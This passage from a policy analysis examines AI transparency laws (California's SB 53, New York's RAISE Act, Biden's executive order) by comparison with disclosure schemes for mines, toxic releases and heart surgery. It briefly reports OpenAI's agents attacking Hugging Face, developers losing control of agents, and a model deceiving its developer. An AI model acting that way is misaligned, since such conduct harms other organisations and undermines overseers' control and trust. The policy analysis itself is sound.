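The main alternative explanation is that the disaster behind the rule itself changed behaviour. Public anger may have put more pressure on companies that sold shares to the public than on other mine owners. Christensen and colleagues found no sign of this after similar accidents in 2006, when both groups of mines responded alike to a new safety law. The two groups had also followed similar trends in the decade before the 2010 rule. These checks make the alternative explanation less likely, though the public may have reacted differently to the later disaster.

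### Who used the figures on toxic pollution?

The Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known disclosure scheme for pollution. Congress created it in 1986, after a disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, raised public concern about safety (The Regulatory Review, *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?*). The law requires American factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but it does not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

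Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA credited the programme. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, pointed out that nobody had tracked these emissions before 1987. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether releases were already falling. The factories also reported the figures themselves, and the EPA checked only about 50 plants in its quality surveys.

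Bui studied oil refineries, which reported some of the largest reductions in toxic releases, and found evidence that the decline depended partly on other environmental rules, which suggests that disclosure alone did not cause it. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which the government regulated directly, also released fewer toxic chemicals, as did refineries in states with their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Earlier researchers had found that polluters' share prices fell when the EPA published the data, but Bui found no significant effect for oil companies after correcting a statistical error. Bui concluded that disclosure may have helped, most probably because state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly.

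Evidence from beyond refineries also suggests that governments were important users of the inventory. *Information Disclosure Policy* compared two ways in which states tried to make it more useful. When a state only republished the raw figures for its factories, companies released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the risk to health hardly changed. Health risks fell significantly when officials analysed the figures and published more refined reports. Pounds released are a poor measure of risk because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. A factory that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild irritant with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen lowers its total but may endanger its neighbours.

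A later EPA programme on greenhouse gases allows a rare comparison between confidential reporting and public disclosure, because plants began reporting their emissions to the agency before it published the figures. A researcher writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023), a Columbia Law School site, found that emissions did not change significantly while only the EPA saw the figures, but fell after they were published. California's confidential reports on AI could have equally little effect unless officials act on them.

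The greenhouse-gas programme exempted plants that emitted less than 25,000 tons a year from reporting. According to the Niskanen Center, the programme led companies that owned plants on both sides of this threshold to reduce emission rates at the reporting plants but raise them by 25 to 60 percent at the exempt ones. An AI developer could similarly move risky work to models below SB 53's computing threshold, though nobody has shown that any has done so.

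### Heart surgeons and their sickest patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors usually have more information about a patient than any database contains. A hospital can therefore improve its published rate by turning away patients who are sicker than the data show.

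Suppose a hospital operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, each with a 2 percent risk of death, and 20 very sick patients, each with a 10 percent risk. It can expect 3.6 deaths among the 100 patients. If it turns away 15 of the very sick patients, it can expect 2.1 deaths among the remaining 85, so its death rate falls from 3.6 to about 2.5 percent. But if a fifth of the patients it turns away die without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 rise to 5.1. Some of the hospital's apparent improvement would remain unless risk adjustment were perfect.

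*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether report cards led hospitals to choose healthier patients for surgery. It used the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with other states. Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. There was no such change among people admitted with heart attacks, whom hospitals have little opportunity to choose because they are emergency patients, so hospitals were apparently selecting healthier people for surgery.

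The sickest heart-attack patients did worse as a result. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5 percent. The evidence that more of them died was weaker. One benefit was that more of the seriously ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. But hospital costs rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

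Other researchers had found large improvements in New York. Dranove and colleagues replied that those studies covered only people who had surgery, so they could miss harm to people whom surgeons refused. Their own conclusion depends on assuming that patients in New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trends as patients elsewhere. Their study also doesn't show whether hospitals improved later.

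Later evidence is mixed. One study in the systematic review *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* found that death rates in Cleveland, which had a voluntary hospital-reporting scheme, fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published since 2000 and found modest improvements in some outcomes. More than three decades after New York's first report card, they still listed avoidance of high-risk patients as a possible side effect.

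### One rule that survived and one that did not start

The EPA's list of chemicals covered by the Toxics Release Inventory grew from just over 300 in 1987 to more than 600 by 1995. By 2004, about 35 states had passed broader right-to-know laws.

EPA's *TRI Burden Reduction Rule* loosened the reporting rules on 22 December 2006. Factories that handled small amounts of a chemical could already file a short form that named the chemical but left out how much they had released. For most chemicals, the rule raised the limit for using this form from 500 to 5,000 pounds a year. This limit covered recycling and treatment as well as releases, and there was a separate limit on releases. The rule also allowed the short form for some chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things.

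For example, a factory that handled 3,000 pounds of a solvent and released 1,000 pounds of it could now stop publishing those numbers. Its neighbours would still know that it used the solvent, but not how much reached the air or water. The inventory remained online, so a casual visitor might not have noticed the change.

Congress reversed the decision on 11 March 2009 in the Omnibus Appropriations Act, a spending law. The EPA (2009) restored the old requirements on 27 April, skipping the usual public consultation because Congress had ordered the change. The looser rules had lasted 28 months. The inventory was still running in March 2024, when the EPA (2024) announced that releases in 2022 had been 21 percent lower than in 2013.

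The SEC's climate-disclosure rule had a much shorter history. The commission proposed it in March 2022 and adopted a weaker version by three votes to two on 6 March 2024, having dropped its plan to make companies report emissions by their suppliers and customers. The rule would have required companies with shares on American markets to describe climate risks that could seriously affect their business. Many of the larger ones would also have had to publish their own greenhouse-gas emissions if these were important to investors.

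States and business groups sued almost immediately, and the SEC suspended the rule on 4 April 2024, before any company had to comply. After the change of government, the SEC's acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, who had voted against the rule, asked the court in February 2025 not to schedule a hearing. On 27 March the commission voted to stop defending the rule but did not repeal it, and in July it told the court that it had no plan to reconsider it. On 12 September 2025 the court put the case on hold until the commission either reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence. Eighteen months after its adoption, the rule had produced no disclosures.

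The toxics inventory had two advantages over the climate rule. Congress had required the inventory by statute, so the EPA could weaken the details but could not abandon it on its own, whereas the SEC had created the climate rule itself under older, more general powers. The EPA had also been publishing inventory data for almost two decades when it loosened the requirements, so state officials, researchers and residents stood to lose information they were used to having, while investors had not yet received any data under the climate rule. Two cases are too few to show which difference mattered more, and the politics of climate change may matter as much as either.

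SB 53 resembles the toxics inventory in that its main duties are in a statute and companies are already publishing documents under it. New York's main duties are also in a statute, but a later administration could more easily drop any further reporting duties that the state's new office creates by regulation.

### How far does this apply to frontier AI?

There are so few large frontier developers that one specialist could read every framework and transparency report. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry about overloaded readers is therefore less serious here than for restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County, where there were about 20,000 restaurants and diners needed a letter grade they could understand at a glance. But the small number of developers makes a scheme hard to evaluate. Christensen and colleagues could compare many mines under the new rule with many outside it. If three of six AI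 developers improve their testing next year, the cause could be SB 53, the attack on Hugging Face, the European rules or better methods. Researchers will have no similar group of developers outside the law for comparison.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. Los Angeles hospitals admitted an average of 213 people a year with salmonella in the late 1990s, which was too few to show reliably whether restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness. Ho and colleagues explain that a handful of outbreaks caused most of the admissions, so a sound study could miss even a large effect. Catastrophes of the kind SB 53 covers should be far rarer, so if none occurs in the next ten years, nobody will be able to tell whether the law prevented one.

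Researchers could count near misses instead, such as cases in which a developer loses control of an agent. Mine-safety citations serve a similar purpose, but they come from government inspectors, who must visit every underground mine at least four times a year, whereas AI developers count their own incidents. Suppose one company examines all its records and finds 80 losses of control, while another examines a representative 2 percent and finds 5. The second company looks much safer but has probably lost control about 250 times. Incident counts would therefore be of little use for comparing companies unless each also published how much of its agents' activity it had checked.

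A simple grade for AI safety would be risky even if someone could design one. Phillip Leslie, known for his research on restaurant grades, warned that health insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria were poor (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Heart surgeons could improve their results by choosing their patients. AI developers have more control because they often choose or design their own tests, so a developer that wanted a good score could drop the test most likely to produce a bad result. Details of each test would be harder for readers to take in than a single grade, but publishing them would make this harder to hide.

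The readers of AI safety documents are mostly researchers, journalists, officials and business customers. They can understand a technical report better than diners or patients can, but Fung, Graham and Weil's cycle also requires them to act in a way the company notices. Mining companies had a reason to respond when their share prices fell. Google and Meta also have public shareholders, so a law could make such companies also disclose serious AI incidents in their financial reports, which investors already read. Nobody knows whether investors would react as they did to dangers in mines, because an incident could also suggest that a company's models are unusually capable.

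Officials are probably the more dependable readers of disclosures. In the toxics programme, state agencies reduced health risks by turning raw figures into analysis that others could use. California's annual summary of incidents will come closest to this, but because it is anonymized, readers will not be able to compare developers.

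## How do the interests of politicians, companies and agencies shape the rules?

Companies have the best chance to weaken a disclosure rule while legislators are still drafting it, because changing a few words can remove a whole duty. According to the Assembly privacy committee's July 2025 analysis, the draft of SB 53 required developers to report any loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or damage to property. The version Newsom signed in September dropped damage to property. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably not reportable, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The earlier wording might well have covered it, since Hugging Face presumably had to pay to repair its systems.

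### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, and would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. If a model caused deaths or property damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. For the least expensive models the bill covered, which cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

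The San Francisco Public Press, a local news site, counted 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition to the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against it, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Newsom to veto it, arguing that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Anthropic instead asked Wiener in July 2024 to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this, and in August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

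Newsom's veto message gave two main reasons. One was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it might give the public a false sense of security. This cannot explain why he later signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The other, that a law needed a firmer basis in evidence, explains his later signature better, because the California Report that he then commissioned recommended disclosure. But the report also recommended outside assessments of developers, and SB 53 became law without the duty to obtain audits.

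| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 after committee changes in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must explain a decision to release one | Developer must summarize its risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | Developer must say whether it can | No specific duty |
| Independent audits | Yes | Every year from 2030 | No |
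| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $10 million | $1 million |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Risks from internal use | Covered by the general safety duties | Assessments go to the public | Summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees in certain safety roles |

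The middle column shows that legislators at first made SB 53 stricter. The Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by Bauer-Kahan, added the audits, which stayed in the bill for about six weeks. On 29 August the Appropriations Committee, which decides behind closed doors which bills go forward, released an amended text. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that this text dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Further amendments on 5 September limited the reporting of stolen weights to cases of injury or death.

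The committee's September 2025 analysis lists 13 ways in which the bill became narrower "to address opposition concerns", but does not identify whose concern led to which change. The letters on file clarify this only a little. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked Wiener for reducing the detail he demanded in safety frameworks. They still wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexible deadlines for incident reports and no duty to justify redactions. They got none of these, so the opponents won a lot but did not control the final text.

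The clearest link between a company request and a cut to the bill concerns whistleblower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm if insiders revealed proprietary information. The final text dropped contractors, board members and most employees from the special protections.

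The public record does not show who made the other changes. Wiener's spokesman said the amendments came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" and that Wiener had talked to TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had made particular edits, the senator's office said it could not answer. The news site then requested the legislative records, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. The committee cited an exemption that allows it to withhold them but does not require it to.

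Companies' lobbying totals cover every subject they lobbied on, so they don't show how much was spent on any one bill. According to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, Google more than $3.5 million, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000. LAist reported that Google spent nearly $11 million in one quarter of 2024, largely in response to bills that would have made it help pay for journalism. Attributing that whole sum to SB 1047 would greatly exaggerate Google's effort against the bill.

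### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which included several duties that California had just rejected or was about to drop. New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, so opponents who had failed in the legislature lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul. They included NetChoice, a trade group, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms (Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025)).

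State disclosure records describe that campaign in unusual detail. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills. One contract was for "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting supporters and organizing petitions. Users saw the group's Google advertisements against RAISE more than six million times. The network said in a memo, quoted in Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), that it supported thoughtful rules for high-risk uses but thought these bills would damage New York as a centre of innovation. The AI Alliance, another industry group, said RAISE would threaten open-source development.

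About ten days before she signed the RAISE Act, Hochul sent legislators a draft that crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text almost identical to SB 53. Lapowsky described the differences in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) covered the compromise that followed.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Final version |
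|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for training | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Safety plan | Reasonable protections, with many parts described in detail | How the company "approaches" risks | How the company "handles" risks, in detail |
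| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, also won a new office with the power to write regulations. The San Francisco Public Press later wrote that they had preserved the bill's stronger provisions on accountability and liability. The final text does not support that. They kept a shorter deadline, a few stricter words and the new office, but lost the release ban, the higher penalties and the wider coverage.

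Hochul's stated reason was that the original bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The objection has some merit, since developers would not have known what "unreasonable risk" meant until a court ruled. But it does not explain why she proposed replacing the 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one, since both are equally specific.

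Donations are another possible explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial. Dayen, writing in The American Prospect, reported that the investor Ron Conway, an opponent of the bill, and Tech:NYC, an industry association, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Bores had held one too, raising $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Hochul also did not simply adopt the local industry's wording. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's language to California's, although Dayen noted that one of its representatives had publicly asked for a bill closer to SB 53. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised the alignment with California. The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but still complained of a growing patchwork of state laws.

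California's compromise became the starting point for New York's. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that a law meant as a minimum would become a maximum, but Bores said the final deal had shown that states could go beyond SB 53. Illinois's later decision to require audits supports his view.

### What politicians gain from disclosure

Two ideas from political science help explain why these bills became disclosure laws. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew argued that politicians look for actions they can claim credit for. R. Kent Weaver added in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit.

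Disclosure rules let politicians claim credit and avoid blame. A governor can announce them immediately, and they cost the state little. Few people can prove that disclosure harmed them, whereas a ban on releasing a dangerous model would deprive a particular company of a product. If a model later causes harm, the company can be blamed for failing to follow the safety plan it wrote. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models, which could also have been blamed.

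The politicians claimed credit for the laws. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, advertised "the nation's first transparency requirements" for advanced models' safety plans. Newsom said the future happened in California first, and Hochul said New York was setting the national standard. This is weak evidence, because politicians boast about most laws they sign. Nobody claimed credit for the cuts, which is more telling. Many of the cuts also removed decisions that officials might later have had to answer for, such as how to set auditing standards or when to widen the law's coverage.

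Other facts fit the theory badly. If disclosure carried almost no political risk, Wiener would hardly have started with SB 1047, or returned to the subject after losing. Bores faced opposition even for a bill that mostly required disclosure. When he ran for Congress, Think Big, a political committee in the Leading the Future network, spent $118,350 against him in one week (Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*). The network's funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Newsom also had reasons to be stricter. Polls suggested that most of his Democratic voters did not trust AI developers to regulate themselves, and he might run for president in 2028. But an advocate told the Sacramento Bee that Newsom needed money from the technology industry.

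A simpler explanation is that legislators chose disclosure because they did not know what standards to set. Both explanations predicted the same law in 2025, but they predict different behavior as evidence accumulates. Legislators who lacked knowledge would be expected to set standards where the dangers have become clearer and to fund staff to read the reports, while those who mainly wanted credit would be expected to make more announcements and postpone any measure that leaves some group worse off.

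California's record since the Hugging Face attack is mixed. Newsom signed laws on auditors that do not require any developer to hire one, which looks like the second pattern. His November 2026 recommendations for baseline standards and emergency shutdowns look more like the first, but he leaves office in January, so the difficult work of carrying them out would fall to his successor. The attorney general's lawsuit counts against the idea that officials want only politically safe gestures, since the state might lose.

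### Anthropic's support and OpenAI's change of mind

Anthropic supported disclosure early and proposed its own rules for it. Its transparency framework, proposed in July 2025, would require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a system card, and forbid them from lying about following the plan. Anthropic suggested exempting companies below certain levels of revenue and spending. It endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the bill's last major amendments.

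In its letter to legislators, Anthropic said SB 53 would formalize what it and many other developers already did, and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It warned that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This concern was reasonable, and Anthropic itself later abandoned its pledge to pause, partly because competitors might not pause too. But a law is easy to comply with for a company that already does what it requires. Anthropic's endorsement therefore shows that it wanted its rivals to follow the same rules, but doesn't show that it would accept rules it found burdensome.

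Google took no public position on SB 53, and Meta set up a political committee with $20 million to support California candidates who favoured less AI regulation. OpenAI's position changed most. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The code does not require companies to publish their frameworks in full, so Lehane's proposal could have reduced what the public saw. OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode who had worked on SB 53, for all his documents about the bill. On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said the law did not go far enough.

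Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity as well as monitoring during training and evaluation. The company said its own improvements had required a lot of engineering work and had delayed its research.

Three motives are plausible, and they can coexist. OpenAI's staff may have learned from the attack, as the timing suggests. The company may also have wanted to look responsible, since state officials were demanding answers and investors were watching. It had also already paid for the new safeguards, so it would gain if its competitors had to pay for them too. The public statement alone is not enough to tell which of these motives OpenAI had, because OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making it.

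OpenAI would give stronger evidence of its motives by taking steps that go against its own interests. It could support a bill that makes developers report any loss of control affecting another organization. Such a rule would have exposed OpenAI's own failures, whereas the proposal that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes concerned monitoring and security. OpenAI could also accept large penalties or let officials choose its auditors.

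Political spending is a costlier signal, but some of it comes from individuals rather than companies. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had $125 million, much of it from Brockman, while a committee funded by Meta planned to spend $65 million and one funded by Anthropic $20 million. Brockman's money is not formally OpenAI's, but a legislator who fears attack ads may not care about the difference. Companies that support regulation may also lobby. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026).

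### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy they called raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposals might create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller ones would have to hire safety staff and buy monitoring technology. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and a rule can be necessary while still favoring established developers.

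Suppose the monitoring costs $100 million a year. A leading developer with $40 billion in revenue that already does it would pay nothing extra. Larkfield, the invented company with $800 million in revenue, would have to spend an eighth of that. A start-up with $400 million would pay nothing if the duty applied only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. So the rule would hurt a medium-sized competitor most, and it would give the start-up a reason to worry about crossing the threshold.

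The claim is much weaker for the disclosure laws themselves. The San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies subject to SB 53's main duties: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These are the incumbents, and they gain little advantage over anyone by publishing documents they mostly wrote anyway.

The bargaining in New York also counts against the idea that incumbents mainly want rules that burden newcomers. RAISE as passed would have covered developers with heavy spending and no revenue, probably including Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. It also had a rule aimed at companies that train cheaper models on the output of larger ones, as DeepSeek reportedly did. An incumbent that mainly wanted to burden newcomers should have liked that version. Instead, OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied Hochul to follow SB 53, which exempts most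 newcomers from the main duties. They seem to have cared more about getting lighter rules for themselves than about burdening newcomers.

One request in California does fit the theory. TechNet and its allies wanted SB 53 to regulate models by their risk rather than by their developer's size, which would have brought in small companies. They had a good argument, since the California Report had also warned against thresholds based on company size. However, a bill that covered start-ups would have had many more opponents, so the trade groups may have been trying to make it harder to pass, and we cannot tell from their letter which motive mattered.

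### Who reads the reports?

The results of a disclosure law depend partly on which agency receives the reports. The July draft of SB 53 sent incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue, but the final law sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which cannot. The office may pass them on, but it must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

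| Body | Main work | Staff and money | What it can do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Coordinates the response to disasters | SB 53 charges developers no fee to pay for the work | Review it and pass it to other authorities |
| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Runs the RAISE Act | Large developers share the cost | Write regulations; the attorney general sues over most violations |
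| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models and develops voluntary standards | Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | Advise other agencies and publish findings |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and promotes European AI | The Commission planned for more than 140 staff in 2024, across all its tasks | Request documents and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines |

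The figures for staff and money are not comparable, and two are from 2024, but the differences in design are clear. New York's arrangement is the sturdiest of the American ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that large developers pay fees in proportion to their share, so the office does not depend entirely on the state's yearly budget. The office is also part of an established department. Since 2017, that department has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and it has fined companies for breaking its cybersecurity rules. The office's staff can presumably borrow those methods. The drawback of fees is that the few companies that pay them will also be the office's critics.

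California's choice makes practical sense because emergency officials know how to alert hospitals, utilities and the police, and they work with the state's cybersecurity centre. But the disasters they handle rarely begin with ambiguous log files from an AI laboratory. If the office receives a report that a model deceived its developer, its staff must judge whether this is an early sign of danger or a curiosity, and SB 53 gives them no power to demand more evidence from the developer.

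An agency's purpose can change quickly without a new statute, as the US AI Safety Institute's did. President Joe Biden's administration created the institute in 2023. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom cited its work on national security risks as an example of the evidence policymakers needed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and said the centre would help American companies innovate. It still tests models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, under voluntary agreements with developers. If Newsom had accepted Lehane's request in 2025, such an agreement might have replaced the duties in SB 53.

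The EU AI Office has the most power to act on the information it receives, but it has to promote European AI as well as supervise it. These tasks may conflict if a strict decision would delay a model that European businesses want. The Office also receives the longest documents. Checking a full model report may require biologists, security specialists and machine-learning engineers, and the largest developers can pay them far more than the Commission can.

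### Reputation and blame

Research on older agencies suggests how these bodies might behave. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, Daniel Carpenter argued that the agency's authority rested heavily on its reputation for protecting patients. Its mistakes are more visible when it approves a drug that kills people than when it delays one that would have saved lives, because the victims of delay are harder to identify. The agency therefore has a reason to be cautious.

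Christopher Hood described a different response in *The Blame Game* (2011). Officials can arrange responsibilities so that blame falls on someone else, follow rules so closely that nobody can fault them, or avoid risky tasks. Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom found in a 2013 study that Israel's banking regulator tended to stay silent when critics attacked it in areas where its reputation was strong, and to answer in areas where it was weaker or still developing.

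Applying this research to AI agencies is inference, because it covers regulators with long histories and clear powers. New York's office has not started work, and California's has handled AI reports for less than a year. Carpenter's argument would apply best to the EU AI Office, because the Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. If the Commission leaves a model on sale and it then causes a disaster, people will ask what the office had read about it beforehand.

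California's office has the opposite problem. If a disaster follows a warning it received, the public may blame it for having known, even if it could not order the developer to do anything. Officials therefore have a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly, so that fewer warnings reach them. Confidentiality strengthens this incentive, since outsiders cannot see a report that the office ignored.

In August, an official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold. That was the most natural reading of the law, so the statement is no evidence of blame avoidance. Better evidence would be a case in which the office rejected a report that clearly qualified, or never asked an obvious question about one. If the office asked for wider powers, that would count against the theory, because an agency that mainly feared blame would not want more responsibility.

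The office's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will be an early test. Officials who want a reputation for competence in a new field could go beyond the required totals and explain how they judged borderline cases and which dangers the definition leaves out, as long as they protect companies' secrets. They could also publish only a page of totals, which would satisfy the statute and give critics very little to attack.

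## What leads governments to repeal, override or keep disclosure rules?

The first American rule that made AI developers report safety information to the government lasted less than 15 months. President Joe Biden created it by executive order on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. California's SB 53 is still in force, although the Trump administration has spent the past year pressing states not to regulate AI. The most obvious explanation is legal form, but the two rules also differed in who used the information and which party held power. A president can revoke an order alone, whereas a statute remains in force until legislators repeal it or a higher law overrides it. Congress could still pass such a law without California's consent.

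### A reporting duty that one signature ended

A president needs authority from a statute to impose duties on private companies. For Executive Order 14110, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies to assess whether industry can meet the country's defence needs.

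The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models above 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to report:

- their training activities and how they protected them against theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights and how the company secured them
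- the results of tests in which specialists tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

The Commerce Department began with a pilot survey. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter whether they had crossed the threshold or expected to within six months, and then to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. It had not issued a final version when Trump took office.

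Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and critics said Biden had stretched a wartime law to regulate a commercial technology. They had a point, since asking for a chatbot's test results is quite different from counting munitions factories. Biden's defenders could answer that a model able to help with weapons or cyberattacks is a defence matter. No court ruled on whether the law covered such requests.

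The reports were confidential, so no journalist, researcher or customer lost anything they were used to reading when the duty ended.

### The campaign against state laws

With no federal rule in place, the main dispute moved to the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the moratorium, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a vote on the moratorium, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1 on 1 July.

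Fewer senators objected to the moratorium than that count suggests. Ted Cruz, its leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. The vote is also weak evidence of support for safety disclosure, because no state had yet enacted a frontier disclosure law. Much of the opposition came from people defending laws that protect children, consumers and, in Tennessee, musicians whose voices AI can imitate.

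It did encourage state legislators. Days later, in *The State of State AI Law* (2025), Phillips-Robins and Singer described frontier bills in California, New York and Michigan. The Michigan bill, sponsored by Sarah Lightner, a Republican, included a yearly outside audit, which neither of the other two then required. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

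Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The programme is worth $42.5 billion, but the bar applied only to money not needed for building networks. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the commission's efforts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

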